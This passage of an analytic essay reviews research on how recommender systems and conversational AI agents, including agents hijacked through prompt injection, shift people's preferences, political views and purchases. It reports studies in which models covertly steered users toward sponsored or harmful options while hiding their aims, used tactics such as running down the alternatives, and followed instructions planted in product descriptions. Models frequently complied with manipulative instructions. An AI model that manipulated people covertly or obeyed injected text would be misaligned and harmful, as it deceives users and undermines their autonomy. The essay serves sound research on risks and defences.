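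The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not try to polarise centrists, whose preferences its recommendations could not change. The same phases appeared with users it had not encountered in training.

A much simpler recommender performed about as well. It picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. The learning algorithm still settled on the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A platform might therefore lose little by avoiding such a strategy, but it might also never notice that its recommender had learned one.

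The strategy depends on opposing articles making people more partisan. Some studies support this, but Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that field experiments with such content have found both increases and decreases in polarisation. If opposing articles made people more moderate instead, the recommender would lose clicks in the second phase for no benefit.

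Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how far a recommender moved its simulated users from what they originally wanted. They represented a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and calculated engagement as

r = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

This makes it possible to score the items a user chose against the user's current preferences, their initial ones, or the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that were easy to satisfy with what they expected to be shown. They also chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting them toward those preferences.

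| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by starting preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement-learning recommender got 31% more engagement than the one-step recommender. But the items users ended up choosing had no value when judged by their starting preferences. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

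The third recommender was also rewarded for choosing items that suited the other two sets of preferences. This mostly kept it from shifting users' preferences, but it lost about 30% of the engagement that reinforcement learning had gained, leaving it below even the one-step recommender. Few platforms would accept that loss voluntarily. The added reward could also hold back welcome changes, such as someone developing an interest in politics on their own.

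Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not all real settings will be like this. They also say that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of preferences occurs in practice. The three simulations are good evidence that a learning algorithm can find a way to increase its reward by changing people, without anyone intending it. But they can't show how easily real people change, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would change.

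### How far platforms use reinforcement learning

There is little public evidence about how widely platforms use reinforcement learning to recommend content, and academic papers sometimes make it sound more dominant than the evidence supports. Lazar and colleagues (2025) write that systems based on deep reinforcement learning currently allocate attention online, but they also say that large platforms usually rank posts by a weighted sum of predictions. A platform can make those predictions with supervised learning instead, training a model on past examples to predict an outcome such as a click.

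Kasirzadeh and Evans say that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to integrate reinforcement learning, and cite two papers by the company. One introduces a general-purpose software platform for reinforcement learning, and the other is about controlling how often to deliver a product. Neither is about ranking the main feed. Carroll and colleagues mention research by YouTube, Meta and others that led to significant improvements in real-world performance, so the method has been used outside the laboratory. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, say that platforms rank largely by predicted engagement.

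Big platforms probably rank mainly by supervised predictions and use reinforcement learning for some components or products. A ranking formula can still favour long-term engagement without reinforcement learning, because engineers can set the weights with A/B tests that last several weeks. The field experiments on feeds therefore probably tested systems closer to the one-step recommender in the example. They provide little evidence about how much people could be changed by a recommender that had learned to change them over many steps.

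### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta collaborated on the largest early experiments, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons and could not censor the findings, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) describes an experiment that switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users from their usual feeds to chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

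Other experiments removed reshared posts or showed users less from sources that shared their politics. These changed what people saw but, again, did not measurably change what they thought. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the second of these experiments.

These results are evidence against the idea that ranking by engagement quickly makes people more partisan, or that a simpler feed quickly undoes the damage. They are weaker evidence about what the algorithms had already done, because most participants had presumably used them for years. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the study, so the study did not compare the chronological feed with the company's normal algorithm.

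### Turning X's algorithm on and off

A later experiment suggests that starting to use an algorithmic feed may have a different effect from stopping. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) paid American users of X in the summer of 2023 to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people in the main sample had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

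Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues:

| Outcome | Effect of turning the algorithm on | Effect of turning it off |
|---|---:|---:|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | No significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | No significant effect |
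| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | No significant effect |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 SD | No significant effect |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | No significant effect | No significant effect |

An SD, or standard deviation, measures how much people differ. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 SD moves someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. That is small for an individual, but it can matter across a population. In this group, 25.2% of people assigned to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The gap equals about one person in 18 changing their answer, the kind of effect that Benn and Lazar call "stochastic manipulation".

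The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts only modestly, from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1%. It also showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear if they later returned to a chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had been assigned to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had not.

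This would explain why turning an algorithm off has so little effect. But people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had opted out of the default algorithm may react to it differently from those who had kept it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics and still found the asymmetry, though they could not rule out differences in personality. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, and it may not apply to other platforms or to X under a different owner.

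The study gives no evidence that X's algorithm had learned to make people conservative because conservatives click more. A system that just promoted engaging posts might have had the same effect, and so might a deliberate choice by the company. Still, the follows show how one period of recommendations can shape what a person sees much later. A many-step recommender would need that lasting influence to benefit from changing someone.

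### Re-ranking hostile political posts

Piccardi and colleagues tested a more targeted change in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. They worked without X's cooperation, giving 1,256 of its American users a browser extension that rearranged their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

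After three days of normal use, the extension pushed hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added them to other participants' feeds for seven days during the 2024 election campaign. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, and compared each group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
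|---|---:|---:|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

Showing one group more hostile posts is probably the closest any of these experiments came to manipulation by ranking. The extension added about 11 posts per person per day, all real posts from other participants' feeds. Afterwards, 74% of participants across all groups said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. A system that only chooses which existing posts to show can therefore make people slightly more hostile in a week without most of them noticing.

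However, the estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.2 to 4.1 degrees in one direction and 0.2 to 4.8 in the other. The effects on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment, and the researchers did not test whether the change in warmth lasted. They found no significant change in how often people visited, reposted or liked, so a recommender trained on those signals would have gained little by adding hostile posts, at least within a week.

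### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the longest of the experiments. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five alternative algorithms. Two moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties or to challenge stereotypes about them. The fifth added news from reliable outlets. The final sample included 9,386 people.

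The algorithms together reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 SD, which would move someone in the middle to about the 51st percentile. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, a small change on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change is equivalent to reversing two and a half years of growth.

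Two of the five algorithms had significant effects individually, the one that also moved toxic posts down (−0.042 SD) and the one that added news (−0.044 SD). The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy across parties or support for political violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. With ten main outcomes and an effect this small, chance may partly explain the polarisation result, although all five algorithms moved the index in the same direction.

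The effects on use differed between platforms. People spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Existing feeds evidently don't always maximize the time people spend on them, which weakens the assumption that a platform must already have found whatever manipulation would be profitable.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* says the project most likely found an effect when the 2020 studies did not because the two projects tested different changes. A chronological feed removes the ranking, but it doesn't specifically remove hostile posts or add constructive ones.

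### What a short experiment can miss

A slow change can be too small to detect in a short experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed made people 0.2 degrees colder towards the other party each week. A seven-day study as precise as Piccardi and colleagues' would almost certainly miss this, but at the same rate the change would reach about ten degrees in a year. There is some evidence that effects don't build up steadily like this. Stray and colleagues' participants spent up to six months with altered feeds, and the effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different algorithms and slightly different measures. Stray and colleagues think that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, and that their study was long enough to capture most of the direct effect.

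Even six months is short compared with the years people spend on a platform, and neither extension covered all of a person's use. Stray and colleagues could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media, so participants who also used social media on their phones received only part of the treatment.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that depend on everyone having the same feed. A simple model illustrates the problem:

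y = y₀ + a·d + b·D

Here *y* is a person's hostility towards the other party. The variable *d* is 1 if that person has the new feed and 0 if not, and *D* is the share of all users who have it. The experiment gives the new feed to a few thousand people among hundreds of millions, so *D* is close to zero, and the difference between the two groups is *a*. If the platform gave everyone the new feed, *D* would rise to 1 and the total effect would be *a* + *b*. Comparing individuals on the same platform cannot measure *b*, because they all experience the same *D*.

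Stray and colleagues expect *b* to strengthen the effect of their algorithms. People who become less hostile tend to share less hostile material, which their friends then see. Journalists, politicians and other people who post for an audience would also have a reason to write more constructively if constructive posts got more attention. Likewise, if a feed promotes outrage, people who write for attention will produce more of it, and even users with a chronological feed will read it. A study comparing the two kinds of feed could then find no difference even though the algorithm had made both worse.

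*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if every user had a chronological feed. In the simulation, engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the runs, and people spread their attention more evenly across the prominent accounts they already followed. The model doesn't cover opinions, and it lets users see only prominent accounts they had retweeted before. It therefore leaves out newly followed accounts, which Gauthier and colleagues think made the effects of X's algorithm last.

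## How strongly can a conversational model influence people when instructed to?

Most experiments on feeds changed which posts people saw. A conversational model can also argue for one option, play down the others and answer objections. When researchers tell a model to do this, it can change what a large share of people choose, and most of them don't notice. The effect on political views was much smaller when a chatbot had to hide its aim in everyday use. In all these chatbot experiments, the researchers gave the model its instructions, so the results show what a model can do once someone controls it.

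### A bookshop with secret sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a hijacked agent. The researchers recruited 2,012 regular ebook readers in the United States and asked each to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books each person saw and secretly marked them as sponsored. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran two studies, in January and February 2026.

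Some participants used an ordinary search page, which listed ten books at a time with two sponsored books at the top. Others talked to a chatbot, which searched the catalogue for them and showed five books at a time, starting with a sponsored one. The chatbot ran on one of five leading American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The chatbot had four versions. The first used the catalogue's neutral descriptions. The second had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third had the same aim, but the researchers warned participants about it and labelled the promoted books "Sponsored". The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

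| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat, told to persuade, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
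| Chat, told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The first two versions both put sponsored books first without arguing for them, so comparing them shows the effect of the chat interface. The second and third have the same interface, so comparing them shows the effect of the instruction to persuade. The total difference is

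61.2 − 22.4 = (26.8 − 22.4) + (61.2 − 26.8) = 4.4 + 34.4

The interface's 4.4-point effect was not statistically significant, so nearly all of the difference came from the instruction. The results were similar for all five models.

The study didn't test a search page with glowing descriptions of some books and dull descriptions of others, which a website could also print, so it can't show how much of the 34.4 points depended on having a conversation. The search page it did test was also much simpler than a real recommender, because it promoted books at random and learned nothing about its users.

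### Detection, cash and second thoughts

After the task, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. Each person's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. Only 22.3% noticed bias in the chatbot that was told to persuade, but those who did were usually right about which books it favoured. When the chatbot hid its aim, 14.6% noticed.

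Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but it still raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by about 14 points over the neutral chatbot, roughly 40% of the gain from undisguised persuasion. An attacker who wanted to stay unnoticed would probably lose a similar amount of influence. The warning and labels reduced the share choosing sponsored books by only 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

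The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of their book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had created real conviction, since people would otherwise have given up the promoted books more readily. I don't think the test is sensitive enough to show this. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar, so many probably didn't care much about any of the books. Being steered also did them little harm, because the sponsored books were on average as good as the others.

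Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. With the three chatbot versions told to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests the labels hadn't made them realise how the chatbot was influencing them.

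### Running down the alternatives

The models could usually persuade people without making false claims. Salvi and colleagues used three other language models to label the tactics in about 1,200 persuasive conversations. Clearly false praise was only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of other books.

The models used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book, so praise couldn't explain why some conversations succeeded and others didn't. The strongest predictor of success was adding caveats and warnings about the other books, then describing those books in a flat, perfunctory way, then linking the sponsored book to the person's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics, and some conversations may have made both these tactics and agreement more likely.

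Tactics like these would be hard to spot in an attention-guarding agent, because it has to leave out most items and describe the rest briefly. For example, a dull one-line summary could lead a user to skip an important post, even if the summary contains nothing false.

### Political opinions

The largest experiments concern politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model told to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

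The average set-up had a persuasive effect of 9.4 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would reach 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

In the same study, conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. If book choices work similarly, persuasive descriptions on a search page would have achieved much, but not all, of what the chatbot did.

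The most persuasive of the eight prompts tested told the model to focus on facts and evidence. It moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Prompts to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values were less effective than the one about facts. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

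Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then had the chatbot write at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one with the highest predicted change. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of GPT-4o. An attacker who can only plant text in a web page could use the best prompt but not this method, because it requires control over how the model runs.

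Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive set-ups, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. Telling a model to invent information produced more false claims but did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims.

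In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a persuasive conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. However, changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and learning new information was associated with a change of opinion but only weakly with signing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models were better than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at changing attitudes and at getting people to give real money to charity.

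### What personalisation adds

An attention-guarding agent would know a lot about its user, so it matters whether personal information makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it makes models only slightly more persuasive. They gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some tests also nine facts such as age, gender and party. This information increased the persuasive effect by 0.43 points on average, and never by more than 1 point.

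Other evidence points to a larger effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. It suggests that the findings may conflict partly because researchers define and apply personalisation differently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) notes that most studies still use the same message for everybody.

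None of these studies gave a model a detailed record, built up over months, of someone's values and reading habits. Such a record might also help in a way that the political experiments couldn't measure, because the researchers chose the issue and the side to argue for. An agent with a choice of products or causes to promote could use the record to pick the one its user was most likely to accept.

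### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Several studies gave a model a hidden aim and had it pose as a helpful adviser. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people discussed financial and emotional decisions with a neutral assistant, one that secretly favoured a harmful option, or one that had the same hidden aim and a set of psychological strategies to use. Relative to the neutral group, people who talked to a manipulative assistant rated the harmful option 0.34 to 0.68 standard deviations higher, and the best option 0.54 to 0.84 lower. The hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as the aim combined with the strategies.

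Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind found something similar in a much larger study. They gave 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, while others read cards that also favoured one side. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had only the goal and was told not to deceive people.

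In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the two sets of instructions often had similar effects on people, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs. An attacker may therefore need to specify only a goal, as Greshake and colleagues suspected in 2023 when Bing Chat pressed a user to click a link in ways its instructions hadn't specified.

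The model's advantage over the cards was largest for investments and smallest for supplements, where the cards worked unusually well. The model's effects also differed between India and the other two countries. A single figure for how manipulative a model is would hide much of this variation.

Chatbots can also draw out personal information. In the trial by Zhan and Such, more than 90% of people disclosed personal information to chatbots designed to extract it, compared with 24% of those asked to fill in a form. The most direct chatbots collected the most information, but people distrusted them and more often gave false answers. A chatbot that offered sympathy and told stories about other people's experiences collected less, but people trusted it as much as a harmless one. A hijacked agent could use this approach to fill gaps in what it knows about its user.

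### Exposing the tactics

A warning can work much better than the bookshop labels did. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. For about half of them, the interface highlighted manipulative phrases during the conversation, named the tactic and explained the chatbot's possible goal. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal than those of people who saw no warnings.

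The interface got this information from the chatbot itself, which had to record its tactic and aim before each reply. A hijacked agent couldn't be relied on to do that. The researchers also had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, but it hardly agreed with human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

Even a reliable detector of manipulative language might miss the conversations that change people's beliefs most. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,035 people's conversations with a chatbot about everyday problems, most of which involved a hidden aim. Of nine measures taken from earlier research on manipulation and persuasion, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

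### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Nearly all of these effects were measured in single sessions, often with paid participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested covert persuasion over a longer period. Participants used either a normal chatbot or one instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. The second chatbot was told to do this only when the subject could come up without arousing suspicion, for instance in a conversation about the economy.

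After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Some users of the normal chatbot had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The researchers had chosen basic income because they expected people's views on it to be fairly easy to change, so the choice of topic doesn't explain the covert chatbot's small effect. That effect was also smaller than the 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues measured when people switched to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks.

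This seems to conflict with the bookshop study, where a chatbot that hid its aim had a substantial effect in a few minutes. One likely reason is that the shoppers had come to make a choice and wanted the chatbot's help, while the chatbot arguing about basic income had to wait for a chance to make its case. An agent that selects the news would have a chance to influence people every day. But a choice between unfamiliar novels is probably much easier to influence than a political opinion.

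Timing may also explain part of the gap, since opinions measured right after a conversation tend to drift back. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants a month later and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, which would reduce a 10-point shift to about 4. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how long their effects lasted, but they cite earlier work in which conversations with a model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. An attacker who controlled an agent for months could repeat a message before its effect faded, though the eight-week experiment suggests that repetition doesn't guarantee a large effect.

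### Who gave the instruction

In every experiment above, the researchers controlled the model and told it what to do. A hijacker would have to produce the same behaviour with text planted in a web page or post. No published study appears to have tested whether injected text can make an assistant influence real people.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a hijacked assistant can influence people. They planted instructions in the description of one product, service or other option, and left the assistant's own instructions unchanged. The assistant, running on GPT-5, then recommended options to users simulated by six language models. Compared with neutral text, the injection made users more likely to accept the attacker's option in every combination tested, by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three agent environments. Matching the option correctly to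 the user's needs mattered more than adding further detail.

The option always met the user's basic requirements, so the assistant never had to sell something useless. The main weakness is that the users were simulated. A language model playing a customer may accept a well-argued proposal far more readily than a person would, and Wang and colleagues say their rates do not describe effects on real people.

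Experiments on injection show that planted text can change an assistant's advice, and experiments on persuasion show that slanted advice can change people's choices. Together they don't establish how much an injected assistant would influence people, because it might follow a planted sentence less thoroughly than its developer's instructions, or drop it after a few turns. The bookshop figure of 61.2% is therefore best read as an estimate for an agent that an attacker already fully controls.

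### Do models refuse?

A hijacked agent would do less harm if its model refused to manipulate people, but the models in these studies mostly followed their instructions. All five models in the bookshop study promoted the sponsored books, and those told to hide their aim did so well enough that few people noticed. The models that Zhan and Such used refused a plain request to collect personal information, but complied when told to play an investigator building a profile.

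Models refuse more often when the aim is plainly harmful, but far from reliably. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models would try to persuade someone of harmful things when simply asked to. Many did, although their developers' policies prohibit it. Claude models such as Opus 4 tried to talk users into illegal or violent acts in about 30% of cases.

A mild suggestion can be enough to bias a model commercially. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt that suggested favouring certain airlines, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the other. Among the leading models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast. When Claude did recommend a sponsored flight, it usually didn't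 mention the sponsorship.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests, and those may refuse more often. But Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 showed that a newer model can also be more likely to follow some malicious instructions.

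## Would a hijacked attention-guarding agent be more manipulative than a recommender?

A hijacked agent would probably have more influence over one person in one conversation than a recommender has in one visit to a feed. But a recommender reaches everyone on its platform, while a planted sentence affects only the agents that read and obey it. The people who proposed attention-guarding agents have compared them with recommenders several times, but their strongest warnings concern agents whose owner turns them against the user, rather than agents that a stranger hijacks with a post.

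### What the proposal's authors claim

Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2024 that agents would probably win their users' trust, which could make them "extremely dangerous vectors for manipulation and political persuasion", and that so many separate agents might be much harder to police. Yet they judged the problem "not obviously worse than the status quo", because people already face manipulation online, including from AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). In the 2025 version of their paper, they present this warning alongside one about hijacked agents, which could act for their users while holding a detailed description of them. They call the threat serious but still "not clearly worse than today's status quo".

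Neither version contains the claim that a hijacked agent would manipulate people more than a recommender. The status quo also includes companions and human manipulators, so an agent could be more manipulative than a recommender without making things worse overall.

In the essay that introduced Attention Guardians, Lazar imagines someone who has talked to the same AI companion since their teens. A right-wing billionaire buys the company that runs it and tells all its bots to nudge their users covertly towards conservative views. Lazar thinks this could be "a much more effective means of mind-control" than buying a failing social media platform. As the owner, the billionaire can change the bots' instructions without prompt injection. The essay discusses injection separately, as an obstacle to general-purpose assistants that handle things like email.

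Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) make the most direct comparison with recommenders in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They call what recommenders do "stochastic manipulation" and consider it usually harmless to any one person, citing the very low click-through rates of targeted advertisements. A "platform agent", which a big technology company would run in its own interests, would know its user "like a close friend". They think this could lead to "much more acute manipulation harms" than are possible now.

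Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, explain why an agent might succeed where advertising mostly fails. Earlier persuasion technologies sent people one-way messages. Building a relationship works better, because people give more weight to someone they trust and want to please. This takes a human manipulator a lot of time and may not work, but an AI companion could do it with almost no resources. In one of their scenarios, which resembles a hijacking, a person knowingly befriends a companion, and somebody else later gains control of it, perhaps by buying the company, and uses it to groom that person. Lazar and Cuéllar concede that nobody yet knows how effective companions will be at this, and that realistic studies would be difficult and possibly very unethical.

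### Nine points of comparison

The table compares an agent following an attacker's instructions with a recommender that has learned to maximise engagement over a long period. The last column shows which system probably has the advantage in manipulating people.

| | Hijacked agent | Reinforcement-learning recommender | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence per conversation or visit | Can argue and answer objections | Can only show items | Agent |
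| User model | The user's values and history, in words | The behaviour of this user and millions of others | Unclear |
| Trust | The user relies on its judgement | Many people already suspect "the algorithm" | Agent |
| Content | Writes summaries and explanations | Selects what others have written | Agent |
| Learning from feedback | Adapts during a conversation | Learns from every click by every user | Recommender |
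| Persistence | One session, or longer if it reaches memory | As long as the person uses the platform | Recommender |
| Reach | Agents that read the text and obey it | Every user | Recommender |
| Avoiding detection | Leaves written claims that someone could check | Leaves only an order of items | Recommender |
| Power to act | Can use whatever tools the user has given it | Can only change the feed | Agent |

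The evidence conflicts on how much the user model helps. In Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiments, personal information made models only slightly more persuasive. Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect on simulated users. In one of their environments, with GPT-5 playing both the assistant and the user, the user accepted the attacker's option 12% of the time when its description was neutral. This rose to 44% when injected text told the agent to promote the option, and to 80% when the text also told it to connect the option with what it knew about the user. In another environment, where the agent's memory system already supplied information about the user, the instruction to make that connection added only 5 percentage points.

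The injected text was the same for everybody, so the agent did the personalising. Personalisation probably helped more here than in the political experiments because the information showed whether an option met a particular need. That matters more for a purchase than for an opinion on a topic the researchers chose. A recommender lacks this kind of explanation but has other evidence, including clicks on things people wouldn't admit to liking.

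Claims about trust are mostly based on AI companions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a "companionship attack vector", in which long-term memory makes a system feel more like a friend than a tool and leaves its user easier to manipulate. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) likewise predicts that companions will be more persuasive than ordinary models, because they may know their users intimately and users become attached to them. Both claims are predictions. An attention-guarding agent also need not be a companion, and someone who uses one to get a five-line digest may trust it much as they trust a spam filter.

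Even that kind of trust would help an attacker, because the user wouldn't check what the agent left out. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can currently read across several platforms and always come across some variety. An agent that did all of someone's reading could control what they saw and how it was presented. It could also express approval or disapproval of their tastes, which a ranking can't do.

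A recommender's main advantage is that it can learn what works. Someone who plants a sentence in a post usually gets no report of how users responded. The agent can adapt its arguments during a conversation, but it may not keep pursuing the attacker's goal. Wang and colleagues tested this in 25 simulated tasks, such as getting a user to take on an unpaid responsibility, with up to five exchanges each:

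| Share of tasks in which | Without injection | With injection |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent supported the attacker's goal at least once | 32% | 92% |
| It did so again after the user had responded | 28% | 44% |
| The user approved everything the attacker wanted | 8% | 24% |

The injection nearly always affected the agent's advice at some point, but the effect continued in fewer than half of the tasks. Some conversations may have ended early because the user agreed, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent stopped pursuing the goal. The difference in the last row is only four tasks, six against two.

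A recommender's manipulation is also harder to detect while it is going on. In the bookshop study by Salvi and colleagues, people were worse at spotting sponsored books at the top of a search page than at spotting a chatbot's covert persuasion. A ranked list has no sentences that could make people suspicious. But the agent may lose more trust once people find out. Only the chatbot's users became significantly less likely to keep their books, so Salvi and colleagues suggest that trust built through dialogue may be unusually fragile when a commercial motive is revealed.

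### A break-even from the bookshop

The bookshop study allows a rough estimate of how many agents an attacker would have to hijack to match a weaker influence on everybody. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Let *a* be the number of percentage points that a persuasive agent adds to this, *p* the number that search placement adds, and *h* the share of agents that the attacker has hijacked. If the other agents are honest, the two methods shift the same number of choices when

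h × a = p, so h = p / a

Undisguised persuasion added 41.2 points (61.2 − 20) and search placement added 2.4 (22.4 − 20), so *h* is 2.4 / 41.2, or about 6%. With covert persuasion, which added 20.7 points, *h* is about 12%. Among 10 million shoppers, search placement would shift 240,000 choices, as many as about 580,000 hijacked agents would shift using undisguised persuasion.

These figures depend on a placement effect that the study could not distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval for search placement runs from 18.3% to 26.5%. If the true effect were zero, a single hijacked agent would exceed it. If it were 6.5 points, the attacker would need to hijack 16% of agents with undisguised persuasion, or 31% with covert persuasion.

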